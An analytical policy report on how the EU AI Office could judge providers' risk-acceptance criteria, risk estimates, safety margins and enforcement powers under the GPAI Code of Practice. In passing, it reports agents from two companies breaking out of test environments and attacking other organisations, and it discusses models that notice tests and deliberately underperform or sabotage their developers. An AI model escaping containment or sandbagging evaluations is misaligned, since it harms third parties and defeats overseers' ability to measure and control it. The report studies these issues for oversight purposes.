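METR's template shows how little a provider might write while still following the Code's structure. The section on acceptance lists what the imaginary company will consider: test results, risk models, the scale and probability of harm, monitoring, regulatory standards and safety margins. The company then uses a structured process to assess "where the model stands relative to our risk tiers". The text does not specify what result would make a risk unacceptable, so a company could copy this section, reach any conclusion it liked and claim to have followed its Framework.

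In the November 2025 version of its template, METR states that it does not believe the template is state of the art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The Code requires signatories to adopt a state-of-the-art Framework, and defines state of the art as going beyond best practice. A provider that filled in the template's blanks and submitted it would have an entry under each heading of Measure 4.1, but METR's assessment would give the AI Office a good reason to reject it.

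Some of the template's promises are stricter than those in the companies' policies. For a model in its biological tier, the imaginary company must verify that testers cannot find a universal way round its safeguards in thousands of hours of attempts, and it must not publish the model's weights. For a model in its tier on automated AI research, it needs a written argument that the model will not sabotage the company, approved by a governance board and an outside organisation. An inspector could check each of these requirements. The template would therefore constrain a company more through its list of safeguards than through its definition of acceptable risk.

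Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards when a model approached a biological risk tier. None of them has publicly said that it cancelled a model because it found the risk unacceptable under its own criteria.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The AI Office could check whether the criteria constrain providers by using dates it should already have. It could compare the changelogs of signatories' Frameworks with the test results in their Model Reports and count how often a provider loosened a tier in the weeks after a model came close to it. A few such changes might be honest corrections, but if providers loosened their tiers much more often after high scores than after low ones, they would be adjusting the criteria to fit their models.

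Evidence about models that failed their providers' criteria would also help. If a provider delayed a profitable release, and its records from the time cite a criterion it had written before testing, that would be strong evidence for the drafters' approach. The AI Office would have to ask for such records, because providers don't have to submit a Model Report for a model they shelve.

The most direct test would be to give outside evaluators a provider's criteria and the unreleased model, withhold the provider's conclusion, and ask them whether the risk is acceptable. If they usually agreed with the provider, its criteria would be clear enough to limit its choices. If two competent teams reached opposite conclusions from the same criteria and model, the provider would be free to choose the answer it preferred.

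## Whether the risk can be measured well enough to set a limit

Two competent teams may disagree about whether a model's risk is acceptable because the provider's criteria are vague, or because neither team can measure the risk. Clearer wording would help only in the first case.

How good the measurement has to be depends on who sets the limit. A provider applying its own tier needs a test that is reliable for its own model. A public authority setting one limit for all providers needs a quantity that OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI would all measure in the same way, which is much harder to achieve.

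Whether the risk can be measured well enough also depends on what the limit applies to. A capability limit might be the ability to complete a simulated break-in to a company network, while a risk limit might be €50 million of expected damage a year. To apply a risk limit, a provider has to combine its test results with assumptions about the outside world.

### From capability to harm

Suppose a provider wants to know how much damage criminals would do by using its model to attack hospitals. It could multiply four numbers: how many groups are capable of such an attack, what share of them try in a given year, how much the model adds to their chance of success, and what each successful attack costs. If 1,000 groups are capable, 3% of them try once, the model raises their chance of success from 5% to 10%, and a successful attack costs €20 million, the added damage is:

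1,000 × 0.03 × 0.05 × €20 million = €30 million a year

Testing the model helps only with the third number. Governments hold much of the intelligence relevant to the first two, as Koessler and colleagues pointed out.

Now suppose the provider is unsure about the first two numbers, and each could lie anywhere in a tenfold range.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable groups | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
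| Share that try each year | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Added chance of success | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Damage per success | €20 million | €20 million | €20 million |
| Added damage per year | €3 million | €30 million | €300 million |

The result ranges over a factor of 100. If the limit were €50 million, the provider could honestly report either that its model was far below the limit or that it was six times above it.

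The extremes occur only if both numbers are wrong in the same direction. If each tenfold range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the result is about 26-fold (10 to the power of √2). But independence is doubtful, because anything that made hospital attacks more profitable would probably increase both the number of capable groups and the share that try.

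*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current risk models assume the quantities in them are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. Modelling the connections between them properly soon becomes laborious, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

### Words, matrices and numbers

Measure 3.4 of the Code lets a provider choose how to express its estimate of each systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues give three examples, which a provider might fill in like this:

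| Format | Invented entry | Expected damage an outsider can work out |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal score | "Moderate" | None |
| Verbal matrix | "Probability: unlikely", "impact: high" | None, unless the provider defines the words |
| Numerical matrix | 0.1–1% a year, €1–10 billion of damage | €1 million to €100 million a year |

If three providers submitted these entries, the AI Office could not tell whether their models were equally dangerous or differed in risk by a factor of a hundred. Even the numerical entry covers a hundredfold range.

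A provider that does not know whether a probability is 0.1% or 1% should not have to write down 0.4%, because false precision could mislead the AI Office more than the word "unlikely" would. But a range would express the same uncertainty and make providers' estimates comparable. The AI Office could ask each provider to attach a range to its words. It would then at least see the difference if "unlikely" meant below 1% at one company and below 10% at another.

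The Code also requires state-of-the-art methods for modelling and estimating risk, but Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what the state of the art is. Until there is one, two providers can use very different methods and both plausibly claim to comply.

### The argument in 2024

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues saw consistency as one advantage of risk limits. A company that measures cyber and biological risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can hold both to the same level. If it instead sets capability tiers separately for each, it may accept much more danger from one than the other without noticing.

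Their main objection was that nobody could estimate the risk reliably. There were few past incidents to learn from, researchers understood little about why models fail, and rare catastrophes are hard to estimate in any field. So they wanted risk limits only to inform decisions until the estimates became more reliable.

They also suggested that a company could ask separate assessors about separate stages of an attack. No assessor would then estimate the total, which would make it harder for the company to produce a conveniently low estimate. Later researchers have also divided attacks into stages, mainly to make the estimates easier to produce and check.

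### Estimating cyber risk

The most detailed attempt so far, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine types of cyber-attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each type, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. It estimates how these numbers would change with an AI model's scores on two hacking tests. It then uses Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the estimated ranges and combines them, to produce a range for the yearly damage.

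Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom provided estimates for one type of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each expert made about 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them. Doing this for all nine types of attack would have taken too long, so the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts.

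Jackson and colleagues could compare the simulated experts with human experts in the ransomware case. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, and in places the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times as high. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Jackson and colleagues also warn that using language models to estimate the risks of language models could be circular.

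The AI available in 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine cases and appeared to reduce it in the other two. The simulated experts' answers indicated that AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than those the researchers had used for attacks without AI, which lowered the average. The apparent reduction may therefore be partly an artefact of the method. Murray and colleagues advised against using their exact numbers for decisions.

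The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Better records of attacks and losses might therefore improve the estimates more than another hacking test would.

The tests also became outdated quickly. In late 2025, Murray and colleagues used 55% as the best score on one of their two tests, Cybench. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93%, so the test could no longer distinguish much between them. Anyone who wanted to keep using this risk model would have to choose a new test and ask the experts again.

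### A common limit for cyber offence

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive a minimum standard for all companies. It started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and made assumptions about how much AI would increase the number of attacks and their chance of success. On these assumptions, giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of expected damage a year.

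They compared this with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's SB 53. They acknowledge that the comparison is rough, because the Californian figure is for a single incident, while theirs is a yearly total, mostly from many small crimes such as phishing.

Public access would add well over $1 billion in damage even with the tenfold uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime. The added damage is proportional to that cost, so it would be between about $13.6 billion and $136 billion. If defenders used AI to cancel out all the added phishing and other low-skill crime, the central estimate of the added damage would still be $18.25 billion.

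The answer is much less certain if the company admits only vetted customers. In that case, the estimate is below $1 billion at the low and central values for the cost of cybercrime, but within a factor of two of $1 billion at values near the top of the range. The estimate also depends on how well the vetting works, which Anterola and colleagues had to assume. A risk limit would therefore be less reliable the closer a model's estimated risk is to it, and a provider and the AI Office are likely to argue about the close decisions.

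Anterola and colleagues recommend stronger safeguards once a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network. This rule does not depend on the dollar figures. Every AI company would use the same test set-up and computing budget, and would fix the number of attempts in advance. In their data, no model released before 2026 completed the attack. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have triggered the rule.

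The rule needs more attempts than this to work well. Anterola and colleagues wanted to prevent one lucky run from triggering it, so they require the lower end of the confidence range for the success rate to be above zero. But with their statistical method, any success puts the lower end above zero. One success in 10 attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25%, so a single successful run can still trigger the rule.

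Ten attempts can also miss a dangerous model. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all ten, so two companies could test identical models and get opposite results. With 59 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one success rises to 95%. Running more attempts would cost more, but it is much easier than estimating how many criminal groups will use the model.

### Biological weapons

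Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and found too little evidence to propose a number. An attack has several stages, and failure at any essential stage means the whole attack fails. Existing tests mostly measure whether a model can help with planning and laboratory knowledge. No agreed tests measure how much AI helps with some of the later practical stages, where the consequences could be greatest. Anterola and colleagues also did not assign values to the number of attempts per year or the number of casualties.

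Studies of how much AI helps people have reached different results. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) contrasts a 2024 study, which found no statistically significant improvement in planning biological attacks, with a December 2025 RAND study, which found that current models can guide users through the technical processes. Both findings may be correct, since the studies used different methods and measured different outcomes, and models improved between them.

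A recent company trial shows how little a small study can establish. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus in a laboratory, using either the developer's new model, Beam, or a competitor, Kimi K3. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and there was one large outlier. The developer concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift" to novices.

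The trial does not support this conclusion. A comparison between two models can show which helps more, but not how much either helps compared with having no model. A small trial can also easily miss a large effect. If 10% of novices would succeed with one model and 20% with the other, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The developer sensibly treated the trial as only one piece of evidence in its overall assessment.

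Loss of control and harmful manipulation are even further from having a numerical limit. Jackson and colleagues note that cybersecurity has a shared catalogue of the steps in an attack, but the other three specified risks have no equivalent.

### Adding safety benchmarks

A common limit could take into account both a model's capabilities and its behaviour. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, Vanschoren (2025) proposed combining the two to decide which models belong in the AI Act's systemic-risk category, not to set a limit. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study, which does not represent the Commission's position.

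Under this proposal, every general-purpose model would take a relatively cheap set of capability tests, along with checks for manipulation and loss of control. Only models that exceeded a capability threshold, raised a warning in those checks or were meant for high-risk uses would then take more expensive tests of specific dangers. These would include safety benchmarks, which measure how readily a model produces harmful output. Vanschoren proposes testing both capability and safety because a very capable model is not necessarily dangerous, while a less capable one may still comply with an attacker's requests.

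Providers could adapt the same idea to their acceptance criteria. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one helps with 10% of criminal requests and the other with 0.1%. A limit based only on capability would treat them alike. A limit that also counted how often each model helps could allow the second on the market and hold back the first until its provider improved the safeguards.

However, a refusal rate on a fixed list of questions is weak evidence of how a model will respond to someone who keeps rephrasing a request. Vanschoren therefore wants human experts to attack the models as well, and recommends reviewing the benchmarks about every six months. The tests for manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage. The proposal would give companies more informative measurements to compare, but no way to convert them into a probability of harm.

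### How wrong the tests can be

A provider's safety margin has to cover errors in its tests and safeguards, whether the provider or a public authority sets the limit. The best available figures on these errors concern elicitation.

Testers can underestimate a model's abilities if they give it too small a computing budget. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved models' performance on the simulated network attack by up to 59%, with no sign of the gains levelling off. In the earlier worked example, a provider added 8 points to a score of 48% to allow for weak elicitation. If its testers had used a tenth of an attacker's budget and the same 59% gain applied, the true score would have been about 76%, far above the 56% that the provider allowed for.

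Repeating a test can also give a different result. The UK's AI Security Institute first reported that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but in a later evaluation it succeeded in 6 of 10. Better elicitation or chance might explain the difference. GPT-5.5's 2 successes in ten attempts, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

Two companies can also get different answers if they measure different results. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, but Mythos Preview finished the whole attack three times as often. A common limit would have to specify whether it applies to the average number of steps completed or to how often a model finishes the attack.

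Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. The Code requires testers to minimise the risk that a model deceives them, for example by deliberately doing badly. Experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop were concerned that models might notice when they are being tested, but the workshop report gives no estimate of how much this distorts results. More attempts would not help, because a model that behaves differently under test may do so every time. A provider that sees signs of this should treat the score as a minimum, since it has no sound basis for choosing how many points to add.

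The effect of safeguards after release is also poorly measured, although it can decide whether the risk is acceptable. In Anterola and colleagues' central estimate, keeping the added damage within the $1 billion limit would require safeguards to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access. The damage would be about $0.7 billion at 1% and about $2 billion at 3%, so a difference of two percentage points would decide whether the model was within the limit.

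Anterola and colleagues had no audited figures for this calculation. A proper audit would need figures on how often identity checks accept false customers, criminals take over genuine accounts, and monitoring misses misuse. Some of these figures may not be public. Providers are best placed to collect them, and because the Code requires monitoring after release, the AI Office has good grounds to ask for them.

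### Results that would make a common limit workable

A common capability limit for cyber offence seems achievable. Independent laboratories would need to run the same test on the same models, with the same budget and enough attempts, and consistently agree on which side of the limit each model falls. The test would have to be hard enough to last for a few generations of models, or the AI Office would need a replacement ready.

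A common risk limit would require several teams to estimate the harm from the same model independently, using the same time period and agreeing on whether the baseline includes competitors' models. If the limit were €50 million a year and estimates could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, only models with estimates between about €17 million and €150 million would be in dispute. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, the disputed range would run from €5 million to €500 million, and far fewer models could be clearly placed above or below the limit.

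Even if teams agreed, they could all be wrong, because they could all have left out the same danger. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current estimates may be lower bounds, since they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A provider needs an upper bound to show that the risk is within a limit. The usual way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, but nobody can do this for catastrophes that have not occurred.

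Researchers can test their risk estimates on smaller cyberattacks. For example, they could publish predictions of the next year's ransomware losses and later compare them with insurance claims and surveys of victims. Repeated success would make their estimates of rarer and larger attacks more credible. They should start soon, because as criminals come to use AI routinely, it will be harder to find out what attacks would look like without it. For biological weapons, the equivalent would be several large trials that agreed on how much AI helps novices compared with having no AI. Loss of control has no similar record of smaller cases for testing predictions, so any common limit in the near future would have to be based on what models can do and how they behave.

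## Whether the AI Office can overrule a provider's judgment

Without a common limit, the AI Office has to start from the limits that providers have written. If it must accept them, the providers make the final decision on how much risk the public faces. The fact that providers write the first version matters much less if the Office can reject it.

The Office might object that a provider's criteria are inadequate, for example because the cyber tier begins too high. It might instead object only that a particular model is too dangerous to sell. The AI Act gives it clearer powers over models than over criteria.

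### The standards in the glossary

A provider's tiers and safety margin must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines in terms of the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Under the definition in the European Commission's text of the Code, a provider may achieve this purpose through best practices, the state of the art or something more innovative.

"Best practice" means whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Thin safety margins would therefore qualify if those providers all came to accept them as best. "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. Academics and public bodies can contribute to it, so those providers do not define it alone.

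| Wording in the Code | What it applies to | What decides whether a provider meets it |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" | Tiers and safety margins | Whether they serve the purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk |
| "State of the art" | The Framework, model tests, risk models and risk estimates | The forefront of research, governance and technology |
| "High scientific and technical rigour" | Model tests | Whether the results are sound, hold outside the test and are reproducible |
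| "Best practice" | One way to be appropriate | What providers accept among themselves |
| "Acceptable" | The risk | The provider's own criteria |

A provider has a weak argument if it defends a practice as appropriate only because its competitors do the same. The glossary lists best practices as one way to be appropriate, but the practice must still be suitable for its purpose. A margin smaller than the errors a provider already knows about is unsuitable, however many companies use it. Signatories also recognise that they will often need at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

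The definition of "appropriate" also protects providers, because a measure must be necessary as well as suitable. The Office could not demand a 30-point margin if the evidence justified only 15 points.

These standards are fairly demanding about methods, so the Office can object that a tier is not measurable or that nobody can reproduce a test. But if a provider used excellent methods and accepted a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a deadly attack, the Office would have to base its objection on the precautionary principle or the Act's duty to mitigate risk. The provider could dispute what either requires.

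Martino Lena points out that the Code also leaves providers discretion over what counts as an adequate justification and how much to justify. The Office can partly make up for this by asking for more justification, since Measure 10.1 requires signatories to be able to explain on request why they chose a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method.

### Powers over an acceptance determination

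The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. The Commission's powers under the AI Act cover requests for information (Article 91), evaluations of models (Article 92), corrective measures (Article 93) and fines (Article 101).

The Commission can request the documents a provider has drawn up under Article 55 and any other information it needs to assess compliance. For a decision that systemic risk is acceptable, it could request the reasons for each allowance in the safety margin, the test results for earlier models and the record of how managers decided to launch. A provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information risks a fine.

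After consulting the AI Board, the Office can also test the model itself if the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lays down the procedure, and according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August. The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including to the weights. It can also have the provider switch off logging of the Commission's tests, which makes it harder for the company to prepare a model for them. With this access, the Office could produce its own score instead of disputing the provider's.

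Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigations if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level. It can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Neither power depends on the provider's acceptance criteria, so the Commission, if it has the evidence, can act against a model that meets every criterion in its provider's Framework.

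Measures under Article 93 are worded as requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act.

### A margin that is too thin

The provider in the earlier worked example has a cyber tier that begins at a score of 60%. Its new model scores 48%, or about 58% with a margin added, calculated as a root sum of squares, so the provider launches it with ordinary safeguards.

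Now suppose the AI Office learns that outside testers got the provider's last two models to score 12 and 14 points higher than its own team did. Adding the average shortfall of 13 points would bring the new model to 61%, before any allowance for other errors. The Office would have good grounds to call the margin inappropriate, because Measure 4.1 lists the historical accuracy of similar assessments among the uncertainties a margin should cover.

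It would probably raise this informally at first. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical compliance dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice", with formal powers available if dialogue is not sufficient. If the provider refused to change anything, the Office would have these options:

| What the Office wants | Legal ground | What it must show | The provider's likely answer |
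|---|---|---|---|
| The calculation and past test results | Article 91 | That it needs them to assess compliance | It has little basis for refusing |
| To test the model itself | Article 92 | That the information is insufficient, or that there is a systemic risk to investigate | The information is sufficient |
| The safeguards the provider has listed for the tier | Article 93(1)(b) | A serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | Reaching the tier does not prove a systemic risk at EU level |
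| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Article 93(1)(c) | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | A milder measure would be enough |
| A fine | Article 101 | An intentional or negligent infringement | The Act does not mention safety margins, and the company took care |

The table does not include a power to order a wider margin. Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain providers' general duties, such as documentation. It does not mention Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The Commission therefore cannot use Article 93(1)(a) to make the provider correct the calculation. It would have to show that the model is dangerous or seek a fine for the infringement.

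The Commission could try to treat a corrected Framework as a mitigation under Article 93(1)(b). The Code's glossary gives this some support by including the Framework among "governance mitigations". But the glossary defines terms for the Code, not for the Act, and a court might well read "mitigation measures" as only safeguards on the model.

Article 93 also requires an evaluation before the Commission requests mitigations. Oddly, it does not explicitly require one before the Commission requests the strongest measures, such as a market restriction or recall. The Commission might therefore ask the provider to limit hacking functions to vetted customers, call this a market restriction and skip the evaluation. The provider would object that this makes the evaluation requirement for mitigations pointless. That objection is somewhat persuasive, and the Commission's request would be easier to defend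 if it evaluated the model first.

Suppose the Office does so and gets a score of 63%. The provider's best reply is that it set the 60% tier cautiously and that real danger begins at 75%. How good this reply is depends on what the provider wrote in its Framework beforehand. If the provider justified 60% as the point where ordinary safeguards stop being enough, the reply contradicts that justification. If it recorded that the tier included a deliberate buffer, the Office would need independent evidence of what a model scoring 63% can do to hospitals or power grids.

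The provider could also point out that other companies use the same calculation. This would do more to rebut an accusation of negligence than to show that the margin was appropriate.

The provider would argue, correctly, that Article 55 of the AI Act does not require a safety margin. But a provider that departs from the Code must show the Commission another adequate way to comply, so it would still have to explain how it had dealt with a known 13-point error.

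Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond in writing. The provider can also ask to see the Commission's file. The Court of Justice would have the final word on the fine and can cancel, reduce or increase it. In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. It could keep the model off the market if there were a risk of serious damage and the evidence pointed, at first sight, to an infringement.

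The dispute might well end in a settlement. The provider could offer to add safeguards, and the Commission could make that commitment binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action. If the provider later broke the commitment, the Commission could reopen proceedings. A settlement would make the model safer, but it would not establish whether the original margin was appropriate, so other providers would learn little from it.

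### Requests and investigations so far

The Commission says it held technical compliance dialogues with providers throughout the year before its enforcement powers began. It may have privately persuaded a company to lower a risk tier or widen a safety margin, so the lack of a public decision is weak evidence that the Office simply accepts what providers write.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. That Article also covers cybersecurity and incident reporting, so the questions may not have concerned acceptance criteria. Mätzler thinks the requests show that the Office expects providers to have used the preparatory year to draft their documents and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

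The Office has also opened a whistleblower channel, which the Code's chairs asked for in July 2025. This could matter a good deal for acceptance determinations, because an employee may know that managers changed a margin after seeing a test score, while the report contains only the final calculation.

OpenAI and Anthropic received further requests in October, after their agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Euronews report on 17 October that the AI Office was investigating both companies. No formal proceedings had begun. According to Stanciuc, the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission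 had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

These cases could be the first in which the Commission reviews a provider's judgment about risk. To find that OpenAI had assessed the risk badly, the Commission would have to explain why running the test was not acceptable given what the company knew. But it could decide the cases on narrower grounds, such as late reporting, or lose them because the Act exempts research before a model is on the market. Neither outcome would show whether the Commission can reject a provider's acceptance criteria.

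A review could also end after the provider has replaced the model. In early December, at least seven weeks after the October requests, the Commission was still reading the answers. Anthropic released a more capable model nine weeks after announcing Claude Mythos Preview. A finding about a replaced model would still be useful if it dealt with the provider's criteria, since the next model would have to meet them too.

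### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office is looking for ways to see decisions as companies make them. On 27 November, the European Commission published a *Call for participants* in which the Office invited experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027. In these evaluations, independent evaluators work with a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period, with access similar to an employee's.

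An embedded evaluator could watch a provider choose its safety margin and might see tests of models that never reach the market. Much about the role seems undecided. In its workshop questions, the Office asks whether evaluators should have access to internal-only models and incident records, who should judge their qualifications, how to settle disputes over an assessment's scope, and when a provider may redact or delay a report.

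Companies currently decide much of this themselves. Martino Lena recounts that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, then committed to embedded outside evaluators a few days later. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

The workshop could strengthen the Office's position, although it will not create a duty to admit evaluators. The Code requires model evaluations to be at least state of the art, so if experts came to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art for some risks, a signatory that refused it would have to explain why its own tests were as good.

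### How official guidance might interpret "appropriate"

The Office could also tell providers in advance how it interprets the Code. Commitment 4, which contains the rules on acceptance, seems to have no official interpretation, but the Commission published one for Commitment 8 in October. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses who in a company should be responsible for systemic risk. It presents its conclusions as practical recommendations, including a checklist, so it is doubtful whether it binds signatories as AI Office guidance.

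Its method would transfer well to acceptance criteria. The method is to interpret a rule using the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and related law, and the rule's purpose, along with two general principles of EU law. These are proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

Most of these would favour the Office if applied to the thin margin. The surrounding text requires a provider to allow for the lack of an outside evaluator, but using the root sum of squares leaves that duty with almost no practical effect. Proportionality would help the provider if the Office asked for a margin much larger than past errors could justify.

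The Commitment 8 report also compares the Code with best practices in other safety-critical industries. If the Office did the same for Commitment 4, it would no longer depend on what AI companies accept. The Office could point out that British and aviation regulators set limits on the risk itself, and ask a provider why it had not set such a limit.

Guidance on Commitment 4 would be harder to write, however. Under Measure 8.1, a provider is presumed to comply if it adopts all the listed arrangements, such as a board committee that oversees systemic risk. Measure 4.1 has no such list, so the Office would have to decide for itself what tier or margin is sufficient, and it could not derive a number from legal interpretation alone.

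### Staff and expertise

In July 2025, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. According to Agence Europe, the safety unit is still less than half the proposed size.

Checking a provider's reasoning takes few people. One competent analyst could find the problem with the thin margin in a day or two, if the provider had supplied the past scores. Repeating the tests takes far more. Suppose ten providers each release two models a year, and the Office wants three people to spend 20 business days on each of the four specified risks. The work would come to:

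20 models × 4 risks × 3 people × 20 days = 4,800 working days a year

At 220 working days per person, a unit of 40 has 8,800 days, so these tests would take more than half of its time. A unit of 100 would spend about 22% of its time on them. With its present staff, the Office can probably examine a few suspicious cases thoroughly, but it cannot routinely check every provider's scores.

The Commission can appoint independent experts, from its scientific panel or a standing list, to do some of the testing. But it must consider whether an expert has had a contract with the provider, or with any other provider, in at least the previous 12 months. Many people who can test the most advanced models learned how by working with the companies that make them, so the pool of independent experts may be small.

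The chairs were as worried about the quality of the Office's staff as about their number. They wanted the Commission to copy the UK's AI Security Institute, which headhunts researchers, hires quickly and pays well above normal government salaries. They also complained that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI, because staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. The Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. One adviser cannot replace the foresight unit the chairs proposed, and without such a unit the Office may struggle to tell a provider that its methods are no longer state of the art.

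### What would settle the point

The clearest evidence that the AI Office can overrule a provider's judgment would be a Commission decision, upheld by the Court, that a provider infringed Article 55 because its risk tier or safety margin was inadequate. Providers would then know that the criteria they write for themselves can be rejected. If the Court annulled such a decision because the Act requires no particular criteria, the Office would instead have to show that individual models are dangerous.

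If the AI Office recalled a model based on its own tests, that would show it can overrule a provider's conclusion about that model, but the provider might keep the same criteria for accepting risk in its next one. A fine for withholding documents would not show whether the Office can overrule a provider's judgment, since the Office could impose it without assessing the provider's criteria.

Smaller signs could appear sooner in the changelogs of companies' Frameworks. If several companies lowered their tiers or widened their margins after the AI Office objected, the Office would already be overruling them in practice, even if it had never issued a fine.
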